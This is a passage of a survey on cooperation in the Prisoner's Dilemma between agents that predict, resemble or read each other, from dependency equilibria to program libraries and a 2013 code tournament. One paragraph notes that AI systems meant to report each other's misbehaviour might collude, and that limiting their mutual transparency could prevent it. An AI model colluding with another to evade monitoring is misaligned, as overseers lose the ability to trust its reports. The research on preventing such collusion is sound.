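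Because the theorem allows so many outcomes, players who can't talk have to settle on the same one. Treutlein suggests that they might aim for the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the common table, this solution is mutual cooperation if the alternative is mutual defection. The theorem shows that the Nash bargaining solution is always a dependency equilibrium if the alternative is a Nash equilibrium, but Treutlein leaves open what the alternative should be when the players don't actually bargain.

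### Where the correlation could come from

Spohn himself states the main objection, that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense". When two players choose separately, neither choice affects the other, yet the equilibrium requires each choice to depend on the other. The definition also takes this correlation as given. It requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with their choices, but doesn't require anyone to have a reason to hold those beliefs.

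Spohn answers that two choices can be correlated without either affecting the other. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, correlated events may instead have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues apply this to the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two criminals separately. The two have committed crimes together for years, and each has shaped how the other thinks. They need not give up the resulting beliefs about each other when the police separate them, and neither has to imagine that confessing would make the other confess.

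Causal decision theorists can reply that decision-makers should treat their own choice as an outside intervention with no causes within the model, so a common cause can't connect the two choices. Spohn and colleagues reject this because agents' beliefs and desires cause their actions. In his 2003 paper, Spohn builds models in which agents include their own present and future decision situations in their causal picture of the world. He uses these models to defend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, and then cooperation.

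This explains how two people's choices could be correlated, but it is less clear that the correlation should still matter to someone about to choose. Suppose their shared history has made both criminals inclined to stay silent. If one of them notices this inclination in himself, he can already infer that his partner probably has it too. If he learns nothing more about his partner by actually staying silent, then a and b are equal for him, and his payoff is 1 higher if he confesses.

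Spohn and colleagues avoid this step with a model in which each player is in one of several possible mental states, and the rules of rationality determine what the player does in each. A joint distribution over these states is an equilibrium if every state with positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff as any other state the player could have been in. They deny that being aware of one's own state is like receiving private information about the world. But their condition compares mental states, not the actions available to a player in a given state. It shows why a player would be glad to be in the cooperative state, but leaves unclear why a player already in that state shouldn't defect.

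Spohn's 2007 paper has the same difficulty. He writes that the players are free to break the connection between their decisions, in which case they defect. If Row could break it while Column still cooperated, Row would get 3 instead of 2. One can reply that if Row breaks it, this is a sign that Column is breaking it too, but that will convince only someone who already accepts evidential reasoning.

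It is easier to explain how players could come to believe in a correlation. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could record how often each pair of actions has occurred, instead of keeping a separate record for each player, and base a and b on those frequencies. They also model players who revise their beliefs gradually while deliberating. This process can settle only at a dependency equilibrium, but it may never settle, and two of the three rules for revising beliefs can gradually eliminate the correlation.

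Treutlein's agents live in parts of the universe that have never interacted, so they have no shared history or record of past play, and he relies on similarity instead. For two programs with identical source code, one program's action is strong evidence about the other's, and a − b is close to 1. It is much harder to tell whether a − b exceeds 1/3 for agents that are only roughly alike, and neither Spohn's definition nor Treutlein's theorem helps to estimate the difference.

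## Equilibria for players who assume they are predicted

In a dependency equilibrium, players can believe almost anything about how the other's choice varies with their own. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed the much stricter assumption that the others foresee whatever a player does, and would have foreseen a different choice if the player had made one. He conjectured that this assumption singles out one outcome, and that the outcome is Pareto-optimal. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for games in which players take turns and see every earlier move.

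### Taking turns

Their simplest example is an assurance game, given here with payoffs from the common table. Peter moves first. He can decline, which ends the game with 0 each, or cooperate. If he cooperates, Mary can cooperate too, which gives them 2 each, or defect, which gives her 3 and him −1. (In the original, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and Mary's defection pays her 2.)

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. Mary prefers 3 to 2, so she would defect. Peter expects this and declines, so both get 0.

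Fourny and colleagues start from the first move instead. They use two principles to find an outcome that the players could foresee and still bring about. The first, preemption, rules out an outcome if a player who foresaw it could switch to a move that guarantees them a better one. Under the second, rational choice, a player takes a move if every outcome still possible after it is better for them than every outcome still possible after the other moves.

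1. Suppose the players foresee that Peter will cooperate and Mary will defect. Peter would get −1, but he can guarantee himself 0 by declining. He would therefore decline, and the outcome they foresaw wouldn't happen. Preemption rules it out.
2. The only outcome left after Peter cooperates gives him 2, and declining gives him 0. By rational choice, he cooperates.
3. Mary has only one possible outcome left, so she cooperates, and both get 2.

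The last step seems strange, because nothing physically stops Mary from defecting once Peter has cooperated. She reasons that if she were going to defect, Peter would have foreseen it and declined, and she would never have had a turn. She is in the same position as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and she reasons like the people who take only the closed box.

In a longer example, a referee adds one dollar at a time to a pot, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot or leave it. By backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. In the version that Fourny and colleagues solve, perfect predictors leave the pot to grow until the last turn. They argue that their method also avoids a known paradox in backward induction, which relies on what rational players would do late in the game even though, by its own reasoning, rational players never get that far. Their method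 uses only the path that the players actually follow.

### One equilibrium, but not always a fair one

Fourny and colleagues prove that a finite two-player game has exactly one equilibrium if chance plays no part and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. They say that the result extends easily to more players. Because neither player is indifferent, whenever a player has several moves with possible outcomes left, only one of those moves can lead to the worst of those outcomes for that player. Every other move guarantees something better, so preemption removes the worst outcome. Repeating this leaves only one move.

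The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal. If another outcome were better for both players, one of them must have ruled it out at some point because a different move guaranteed that player more. But the equilibrium is worth even less to that player, so the same move would have ruled out the equilibrium too.

However, one player may still do very badly. Consider a full Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns, with the common table, so that Mary also gets a move if Peter defects. Backward induction leads to mutual defection. The two principles lead somewhere else:

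1. Peter can guarantee himself 0 by defecting. This rules out the outcome in which he cooperates and Mary defects.
2. Cooperating now guarantees him 2, which rules out mutual defection.
3. Defecting now guarantees him 3, so he defects, and Mary cooperates.

Peter gets 3 and Mary gets −1, although she could guarantee herself 0 by always defecting. She can't deter him by planning to answer defection with defection. If she would do that, Peter would have foreseen it and cooperated, so she would never face a defection to punish. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium isn't always better for both players than backward induction, and in this game Mary, who moves second, loses because she is predictable.

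### Choosing at the same time

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017), Fourny applies the idea to players who choose simultaneously, for example in separate rooms. He assumes that they are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, not only in the actual one. He calls the result the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, and finds it by repeatedly removing outcomes that a player who foresaw them would refuse:

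1. For each action, find the player's worst payoff among the remaining outcomes. Ignore actions with no outcomes left.
2. The highest of these worst payoffs is what the player can guarantee. Remove every outcome that gives some player less than that player's guarantee.
3. Repeat until nothing more changes.

With the common table, this takes two rounds.

| Round | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Guaranteed payoff | Outcomes removed |
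|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | 0 | 0 | both outcomes in which only one player cooperates |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 2 | mutual defection |

Only mutual cooperation is left. The first round is uncontroversial, since a player who knew they would get −1 by cooperating would defect instead and get at least 0. The second round needs the stronger assumption. Suppose Row defects and knows that Column will defect too. If Row had cooperated, both players would still have been rational and predicted the outcome. Column could not then have defected, because Row would have foreseen a payoff of −1 and refused to cooperate. So both would have cooperated, and Row would have got 2 instead of 0.

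Cooperating is rational by similar reasoning. If Row had defected, Column would have foreseen it and defected too rather than accept a payoff of −1, so Row would have received 0 instead of 2.

Unlike the argument from similarity, this reasoning doesn't rely on the two players being in the same position, so it also applies to asymmetric games. In one of Fourny's examples, each player has three actions, and the only Nash equilibrium gives Row 5 and Column 6. The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium gives them 6 and 8, even though Row could get 7 by switching actions if Column's action stayed the same.

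As in games with turns, players must never be indifferent between two outcomes, and they can't randomise. A game then has at most one Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, which is Pareto-optimal because an outcome better for everyone would also have survived every round. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extends the method to games in which players see some earlier moves but not others. Any equilibrium in these games is also unique and Pareto-optimal.

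### When no outcome survives

Some simultaneous games have no Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. One example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Fourny's version, they get 0 each if they crash and 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the first round removes the crash. With the crash removed, going straight guarantees 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes. The game therefore has no equilibrium. Whichever outcome the drivers foresaw, at least one of them would refuse it. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three actions per player had an equilibrium, so about a quarter had none.

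Superrational drivers would both swerve, which is the better of the two matching outcomes. Fourny proves that his equilibrium agrees with superrational play in every symmetric game where the equilibrium exists. If the players chose different actions in equilibrium, swapping them would give a second equilibrium, but there can be only one. They must therefore choose the same action, and because the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, that action is the best one to share. Chicken has a superrational solution but no such equilibrium, so perfect prediction is the more demanding assumption.

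It also requires players who, in the first round, treat mutual defection as possible, although perfect logicians would already know that it isn't. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, deals with this by giving the players a weaker grasp of logic in imagined situations further from the actual one. He conjectures that no players could have both a complete grasp of logic and complete knowledge of each other's choices and rationality in every possible world.

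### When the other player may notice a change of plan

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) assumes only partial transparency. Its players believe that if they changed their strategy, the other player might change theirs too.

Halpern and Pass suppose that all players are rational, that each player believes the others would stay rational even if it switched strategies, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. These assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of another. The same test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. In the common table, cooperating can pay as much as 2 and defecting as little as 0, so neither is ruled out and both are consistent with rationality.

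To get a definite answer, Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, put a number on transparency. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and thinks Column will cooperate with probability β. Row also believes that if Row decided to defect instead, Column would notice with probability α and defect in response. With the common table:

- If Row cooperates, Row expects 3β − 1.
- If Row defects, Column cooperates only with probability (1 − α)β, so Row expects 3(1 − α)β.

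Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3β − 1 ≥ 3(1 − α)β, which simplifies to αβ ≥ 1/3. If Row is certain that Column intends to cooperate (β = 1), a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. If β is 1/2, α has to be at least 2/3. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection doesn't make cooperation worthwhile.

The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for dependency equilibria, because αβ is the amount by which defecting lowers Column's probability of cooperating. But here the drop happens because Column notices something and reacts, so a causal decision theorist who believed in this kind of leak would accept the calculation.

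In larger groups, the effect of transparency depends on the game. Suppose each of N players has a dollar, and every dollar contributed to a common pool returns 40 cents to each player. Capraro and Halpern's condition for contributing then becomes 0.4αβ(N − 1) ≥ 0.6. With three players, αβ must be at least 0.75, but with eleven it only needs to be 0.15, because more people might notice a player holding back and stop contributing themselves. In a price war between firms, however, cooperation becomes harder as the number of firms grows. Experimenters have found the same trends in both games.

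### Do people think they are transparent?

Most of these experiments are anonymous and run over computers, so nobody can notice a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs arguably don't apply. In the published version of the paper (2016), they cite evidence that people overestimate how easily others can read them, including evidence that liars overestimate how detectable their lies are. They also cite experiments in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait, which supports treating cooperation as the default plan.

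The model also explains a puzzling result by Shafir and Tversky: 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. If the other player has already chosen, noticing that their opponent has changed plans can no longer affect their choice.

This evidence is indirect. Capraro and Halpern say researchers still need to test whether people believe they are partly transparent, and to estimate α. They also acknowledge that Charness and Rabin's model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in these games. A mistaken α could also persist, because someone who always cooperates never finds out whether others would have noticed a defection.

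### Would the prediction have been different?

With perfect prediction, there is no leak to explain why Column's choice would change if Row's did. Suppose both players cooperate and each has correctly predicted that the other would. It doesn't follow that Column would have predicted a defection if Row had defected. Column might have wrongly expected cooperation and still cooperated, and Row would have got 3.

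Fourny answers that the opposite view is also an assumption. A Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player had chosen differently, the others' choices would have stayed the same. Fourny calls this assumption "strong free choice", meaning that a decision can be correlated only with things it could have caused. He proposes a weaker notion, in which a player could have acted differently but the others would then have predicted that different action. Following Dupuy, he distinguishes this dependence from causation. His example is a pair of entangled particles, where he says that a different measurement result for one would have gone with a different result for the other, although neither causes the other.

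Fourny also distinguishes his approach from evidential decision theory. His players ask what would have happened if they had defected, not what defecting would indicate. Causal decision theorists also ask what would have happened, but they assume that the prediction would have stayed the same. Fourny's approach and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Independence is an assumption, as Fourny says, but so is dependence, and which one fits a case depends on how the prediction is made. If Column simulates Row's program, a different program could lead to a different prediction. Fourny's players cannot inspect each other's programs, so they predict each other by working out the equilibrium. Column's calculation gives mutual cooperation whatever Row then does, so Column would probably have reached the same answer if Row had defected.

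Fourny replies that choosing an eliminated action would show that the player wasn't rational in Fourny's sense, or didn't act on the best available knowledge, so the theory's assumptions would not hold. This keeps the theory consistent but gives Row no reason to accept the assumptions. Fourny adds that they need not be true, because players who merely believe them will reach the same outcome. Two believers get 2 each, but a believer who meets someone who reasons from dominance gets −1.

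## Computed populations and how much players must see of each other

Spohn's and Fourny's players believe that their choices are linked, but nothing in the game creates the link. A modeller can create one by giving each player's program some information about the other program before it acts. In an ordinary program game, each program reads the other's full text. Several recent studies give the programs less information and compute how much they need in order to cooperate.

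### One number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program a single number measuring how much the two programs differ. The simplest programs have one setting, a threshold, and cooperate if the number they receive is at most that threshold. Otherwise they defect. For these programs, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

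If Row's threshold is 0.5 and Column's is 0.75, the gap is 0.25. Row cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, and Column if its noise is at most 0.5, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and get 2 each. Suppose Row lowers its threshold by d, where d is at most 0.5:

- Column's program now sees a gap of d and cooperates with probability 1 − d. This costs Row 3d.
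- Row's program sees the same gap and also has a stricter threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. This saves Row 2d.

Row gets 2 − d. Lowering the threshold further only makes Column defect more, since Row's program already always defects. Raising it above 1 also widens the gap and gains Row nothing. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium. Any shared threshold θ between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium and gives each player 2θ. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, in which both programs always defect.

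The noise makes this tolerance possible. Without it, if both thresholds were 1 and Row's dropped to 0.4, the gap would be 0.6, so Row's program would defect while Column's still cooperated. Only thresholds of exactly 0 would support cooperation, and such programs would be as intolerant of small differences as CliqueBot. With noise, even a small gap makes the other program defect more often. The amount of noise doesn't matter, because players can scale their thresholds to match it, but it needs an upper limit. If it could be arbitrarily large, as with a bell curve, no equilibrium of these programs would have full cooperation.

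Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof uses a measure that is 0 for the intended pair of programs and 1 whenever a player deviates. Such a measure can support unequal outcomes, such as one in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates two-thirds of the time. With the common table, Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2⅓.

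More natural measures exclude this. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does, and a player can take any action while looking as different as possible. Then in a symmetric game where each action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, such as the common table, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, a player who got less than the other could gain by submitting a copy of the other's program. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but the theorem removes the bargaining problem that other folk theorems leave open.

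The argument needs no evidential reasoning because the players choose programs, but it does need a number that both sides can trust. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply it, or that agents might see that they both came from the same code base. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that receive signals of their similarity. It defines a b-similarity equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium when the similarity b is 0. In some games, the best symmetric outcome is the only such equilibrium when b is close enough to 1.

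### Whether selfish training finds these equilibria

A threshold is easy to choose by hand, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested learning in a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions are to each. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Each player's program is a neural network that also receives the noisy measure of difference. The players take turns adjusting their own networks to increase their payoff against the other's current network.

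In 26 runs that started from random networks, training generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. The rule "cooperate with similar programs" is a best reply to a program that already follows it. Against any other program, defecting is at least as good, so neither player has a reason to adopt the rule first.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks. All 28 runs produced networks that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. The researchers then applied the same selfish training as before, and 26 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as expected from the theorem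 about equal payoffs.

The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first but quickly lost some of that cooperation during the selfish phase. Because pretraining had directly rewarded them for cooperating with a copy, the experiment shows that selfish training can preserve some cooperation between similar programs, but not that it would produce cooperation from scratch.

### A library of eight programs

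Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem of discovery by giving the players a fixed list of finished programs. They first let the programs read each other's full text. Their main library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate the opponent:

- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
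- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies what its own opponent does against MirrorBot.

The table gives the row program's payoff in each match, assuming a large proof budget.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | D | O | E | Dupoc | Cupod |
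|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

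The asterisks mark two matches that depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table uses the default assumption that the proofs don't fit within the budget.

Players may choose a program at random, so an equilibrium can be a mixture. Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria, which fall into three separate groups:

- **Full cooperation.** Both players use mixtures of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and each gets 2.
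- **Partial cooperation.** Both players choose CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6. They both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches on average, and each gets 1.5.
- **Full defection.** Both players use DefectBot, sometimes mixed with OBot, and each gets 0.

DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. This bound follows from the payoff table. Let c and t be the probabilities of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in a cooperative mixture. Against this mixture, DefectBot earns 3c and OBot earns 2c + 3t. Neither payoff can exceed 2, or the other player would switch to that program. So c is at most 2/3, and c + t is at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9. DupocBot has to supply the remaining probability.

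### Which programs spread

The players in this game have no way to agree on an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues examined which one a population would reach if successful programs became more common. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs meet at random and each program's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mixture equally likely.

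All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived. These programs always cooperate with each other, so once the other programs have died out, they earn the same and their shares stop changing. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

DefectBot earns more than DupocBot only against CooperateBot, where it gets 3 instead of 2. It earns 2 or 3 less than DupocBot against TitForTatBot, EBot, CupodBot and DupocBot itself. It can therefore outgrow DupocBot only when CooperateBot is common and those four are rare, and few of the random starting populations meet both conditions. Random draws from all mixtures also almost never produce a population that begins with almost nothing but DefectBot, so they rarely test that case.

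The result depends slightly on which programs are in the library. Removing CupodBot leaves all 1,000 runs cooperative. Adding CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot, which defects only against DupocBot, lowers the share of cooperative runs to 97.5%, with 23 populations still defecting when the simulation ends. Against DupocTrollBot, DefectBot gets 3 and DupocBot gets 0. If the library also includes CIMCIC and a related program, DIMDID, every run is cooperative again. CIMCIC behaves much like DupocBot, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it and so cooperates with it.

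The two unresolved matches matter about as much. If the proofs fit within the budget, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot and gets 2 from each instead of 3. Two more partially cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, while the other 41 are still defecting at the end.

### Replacing the opponent's text with a belief

Duclaux and colleagues then reduced what the programs could learn. Under partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to every program in the library. A transparency map specifies which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit.

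To act on beliefs, each of the eight programs uses a new rule that applies its old rule to every candidate opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least a fixed number, called the caution parameter. Suppose DupocBot assigns 60% to its opponent being DupocBot, 25% to TitForTatBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. This version of DupocBot is exploitable, since the opponent may be the DefectBot to which it gave a low probability.

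The beliefs give each candidate program a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the true opponent, and a separate setting determines how steeply. The researchers measured distance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many programs in the library the two programs act differently against. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

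To compare the two, they define transparency as the average fraction by which a signal drawn from the belief reduces uncertainty about the opponent's identity. It is 0 if the belief is the same for every opponent and 1 if the belief identifies the opponent with certainty. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

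The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and found a sharp threshold at each level of caution. With the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and no simulated population cooperates. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it.

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural measure | Threshold, syntactic measure |
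|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information. At a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough, because any other belief assigns some probability to the other player being DefectBot. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended in it above the threshold. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural measure, where they cycled among four programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

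Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this result because cooperation can be unwelcome. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, cooperation between them is collusion, and limiting what they can learn about each other might prevent it.

That argument should not rely heavily on the exact thresholds, because they depend on the default assumption about the two unresolved matches. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues therefore do not claim a single threshold in that case.

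The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The true opponent is always the most probable candidate, since its distance from itself is 0. A program that picked the most probable candidate could therefore identify its opponent at any transparency above 0, and could cooperate with its own copy and defect against everyone else. No program in the library does this. The experiment measures how much information programs need if they add up probabilities and compare the total with a fixed level, and a program using a better method could need far less.

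### Programs as adjustable numbers

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the library with programs that can vary continuously, so players can improve them in small steps. Each player chooses a number, x for Row and y for Column. Row's program cooperates with probability σ(x + γy) and Column's with probability σ(y + γx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly each program responds to the other player's number, with no response when γ is 0.

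Each player learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing its own number slightly in the direction that raises its payoff. With the common table, the coupling needed for cooperation follows in four steps. Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate.

1. Row's expected payoff is 3q − p.
2. If Row raises x slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), and q rises at the rate γq(1 − q).
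3. Row's payoff therefore changes at the rate 3γq(1 − q) − p(1 − p).
4. If both players are equally likely to cooperate, this equals (3γ − 1)p(1 − p), which is positive exactly when γ is above 1/3.

Above the threshold of 1/3, each player gains by becoming slightly more cooperative, because the other program responds strongly enough to outweigh what the player gives up. Dependency equilibria and translucent players have the same threshold.

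For other symmetric games, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. When both players cooperate half the time, the threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), if the denominator is positive. Todorov and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, which gives a threshold of 3/7. They tested 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 starting points each, and learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value.

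The threshold describes only small changes, so the point that learning reaches may not be an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.5 with the common table and both numbers have risen to a maximum of 5. Each player gets almost 2 and would get less if it lowered its number slightly. But if Row drops its number to −5, its program cooperates only 8% of the time while Column's still cooperates 92% of the time, and Row gets 2.70. Todorov and colleagues found the same problem in their game at γ = 0.7. At γ = 1.5, mutual cooperation passed their test for an equilibrium.

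### Learning from a cold start

In this basic model the modeller sets γ, and a player can't make its program ignore the other player's number. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how their programs respond. Each program was a small neural network with one weight on its own player's number and another on the other player's. The ratio of the second weight to the first corresponds to γ.

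Networks that started with weights of 1 and 1.5, well above the threshold, reached high payoffs for both players. Networks that started with both weights at 0 did not reliably learn to cooperate. The experiment used only five random starts for each condition, too few to estimate reliably how often networks that start at 0 fail.

There is good reason to expect selfish learners to fail, because they get no reward for the responsiveness on which cooperation depends. If Column's program stays fixed, making Row's program more responsive changes only what Row does. It gives Column a reason to cooperate later, but Row's gradient doesn't include that effect.

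Earlier work on transparent learners ran into the same difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues report that Adrian Hutter (2020) trained programs with the structure of ε-grounded FairBot, leaving only a few parameters for the learners to set. Even so, players who learned best replies to each other did not reach the cooperative equilibria. They did reach mutual cooperation with opponent shaping, in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns next. In the experiments on similarity, opponent shaping also found cooperation, though less reliably than the special pretraining.

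### What a hand-picked library can show

The populations in the library study cooperated so readily because someone had already written DupocBot. Selection only had to make it more common, whereas the learners had to build a conditional rule out of parts that brought no benefit on their own. Without DupocBot, the payoff table for the library of eight has no fully cooperative equilibrium, because a player could gain by switching to DefectBot or OBot against any fully cooperative mixture of the remaining programs.

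Conclusions about particular programs are just as sensitive. DupocBot is necessary for full cooperation in the main library only because the library also contains OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot. Without OBot, no program on the list earns more than 2 against TitForTatBot, so both players submitting TitForTatBot is also an equilibrium. All four libraries that Duclaux and colleagues compare contain both DupocBot and OBot, so their robustness checks don't reveal either dependence.

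Computations on a limited library of programs can still show what is possible. They show that a rule which rewards provable cooperation can spread from a minority among varied rivals, and that mutual defection can remain an equilibrium even when few populations converge to it. They can also expose weaknesses, as the troll programs did. Some results hold beyond the library. DupocBot paired with its copy is an equilibrium against every possible program, because the proof does not depend on the library. The percentages of cooperative runs have no such proof and depend on which programs the researchers included, on the equal weight given to every starting mixture, and on the assumption that proofs and simulations use no resources.

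## Tournaments of programs written by people and by language models

In a tournament, the entrants, not a researcher, choose the programs, and each program has to finish within seconds on a real computer. Some contests where programs can read each other's code have used a repeated game, in which players can cooperate simply because they will meet again, so a one-shot contest is a better test of what reading the opponent's code adds. The contests used their own payoffs, not the common table.

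### A one-shot tournament in 2013

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament on LessWrong with a prize of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $50. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to return C or D. It could use random numbers, a clock and parallel threads, but not open files. Every program played every other program once but never played itself, and entrants weren't allowed to copy each other's code, so a CliqueBot would have had no program to cooperate with. Each program got 1 point for mutual defection, and a program that cooperated with a defector got 0.

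A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff it would have had by cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that no program would gain by failing to answer or by making its opponent fail. A commenter pointed out that a defector still benefits in a contest for first place when its opponent runs out of time, because the opponent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, while the defector still gets 1. Mennen didn't expect this to matter much.

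Twenty-one people or teams entered the tournament. According to Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), the top three programs all ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, using a program that defected 80% of the time. The next two, rpglover64 with 38 points and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36, each cooperated half the time.

Luck strongly affected the tournament scores. Three entrants submitted CooperateBot, and these identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

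| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.08 | cooperated only with CooperateBots, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.15 | meant to copy the opponent's simulated move, but defected in every official match |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 34.95 | defected at random, 80% of the time |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.37 | simulated the opponent and defected if the opponent's code changed length |
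| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.48 | cooperated at random, half the time |
| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.03 | cooperated at random, half the time |
| **Three CooperateBots** | 24, 26, 28 | about 26.1 each | always cooperated |

### How the best programs won

Quinn's program did well by passing other entrants' tests and then defecting in the real match. Mennen's announcement included an example program that cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with CooperateBot, and several entrants used similar tests. If an opponent simulated Quinn's program against anything other than CooperateBot, the simulation took nine seconds, and a second one exceeded the time limit. Quinn reasoned that such opponents would defect anyway, so the delay could lower their score by 1 without lowering its own. The commenter had noticed this gap.

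Selbram's program was supposed to cooperate. It simulated its opponent and copied the result, but it also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly, to screen out programs that didn't simulate seriously. It never cooperated in the official run, so it behaved like DefectBot. Selbram had expected many more programs of the same kind and a lot of mutual cooperation.

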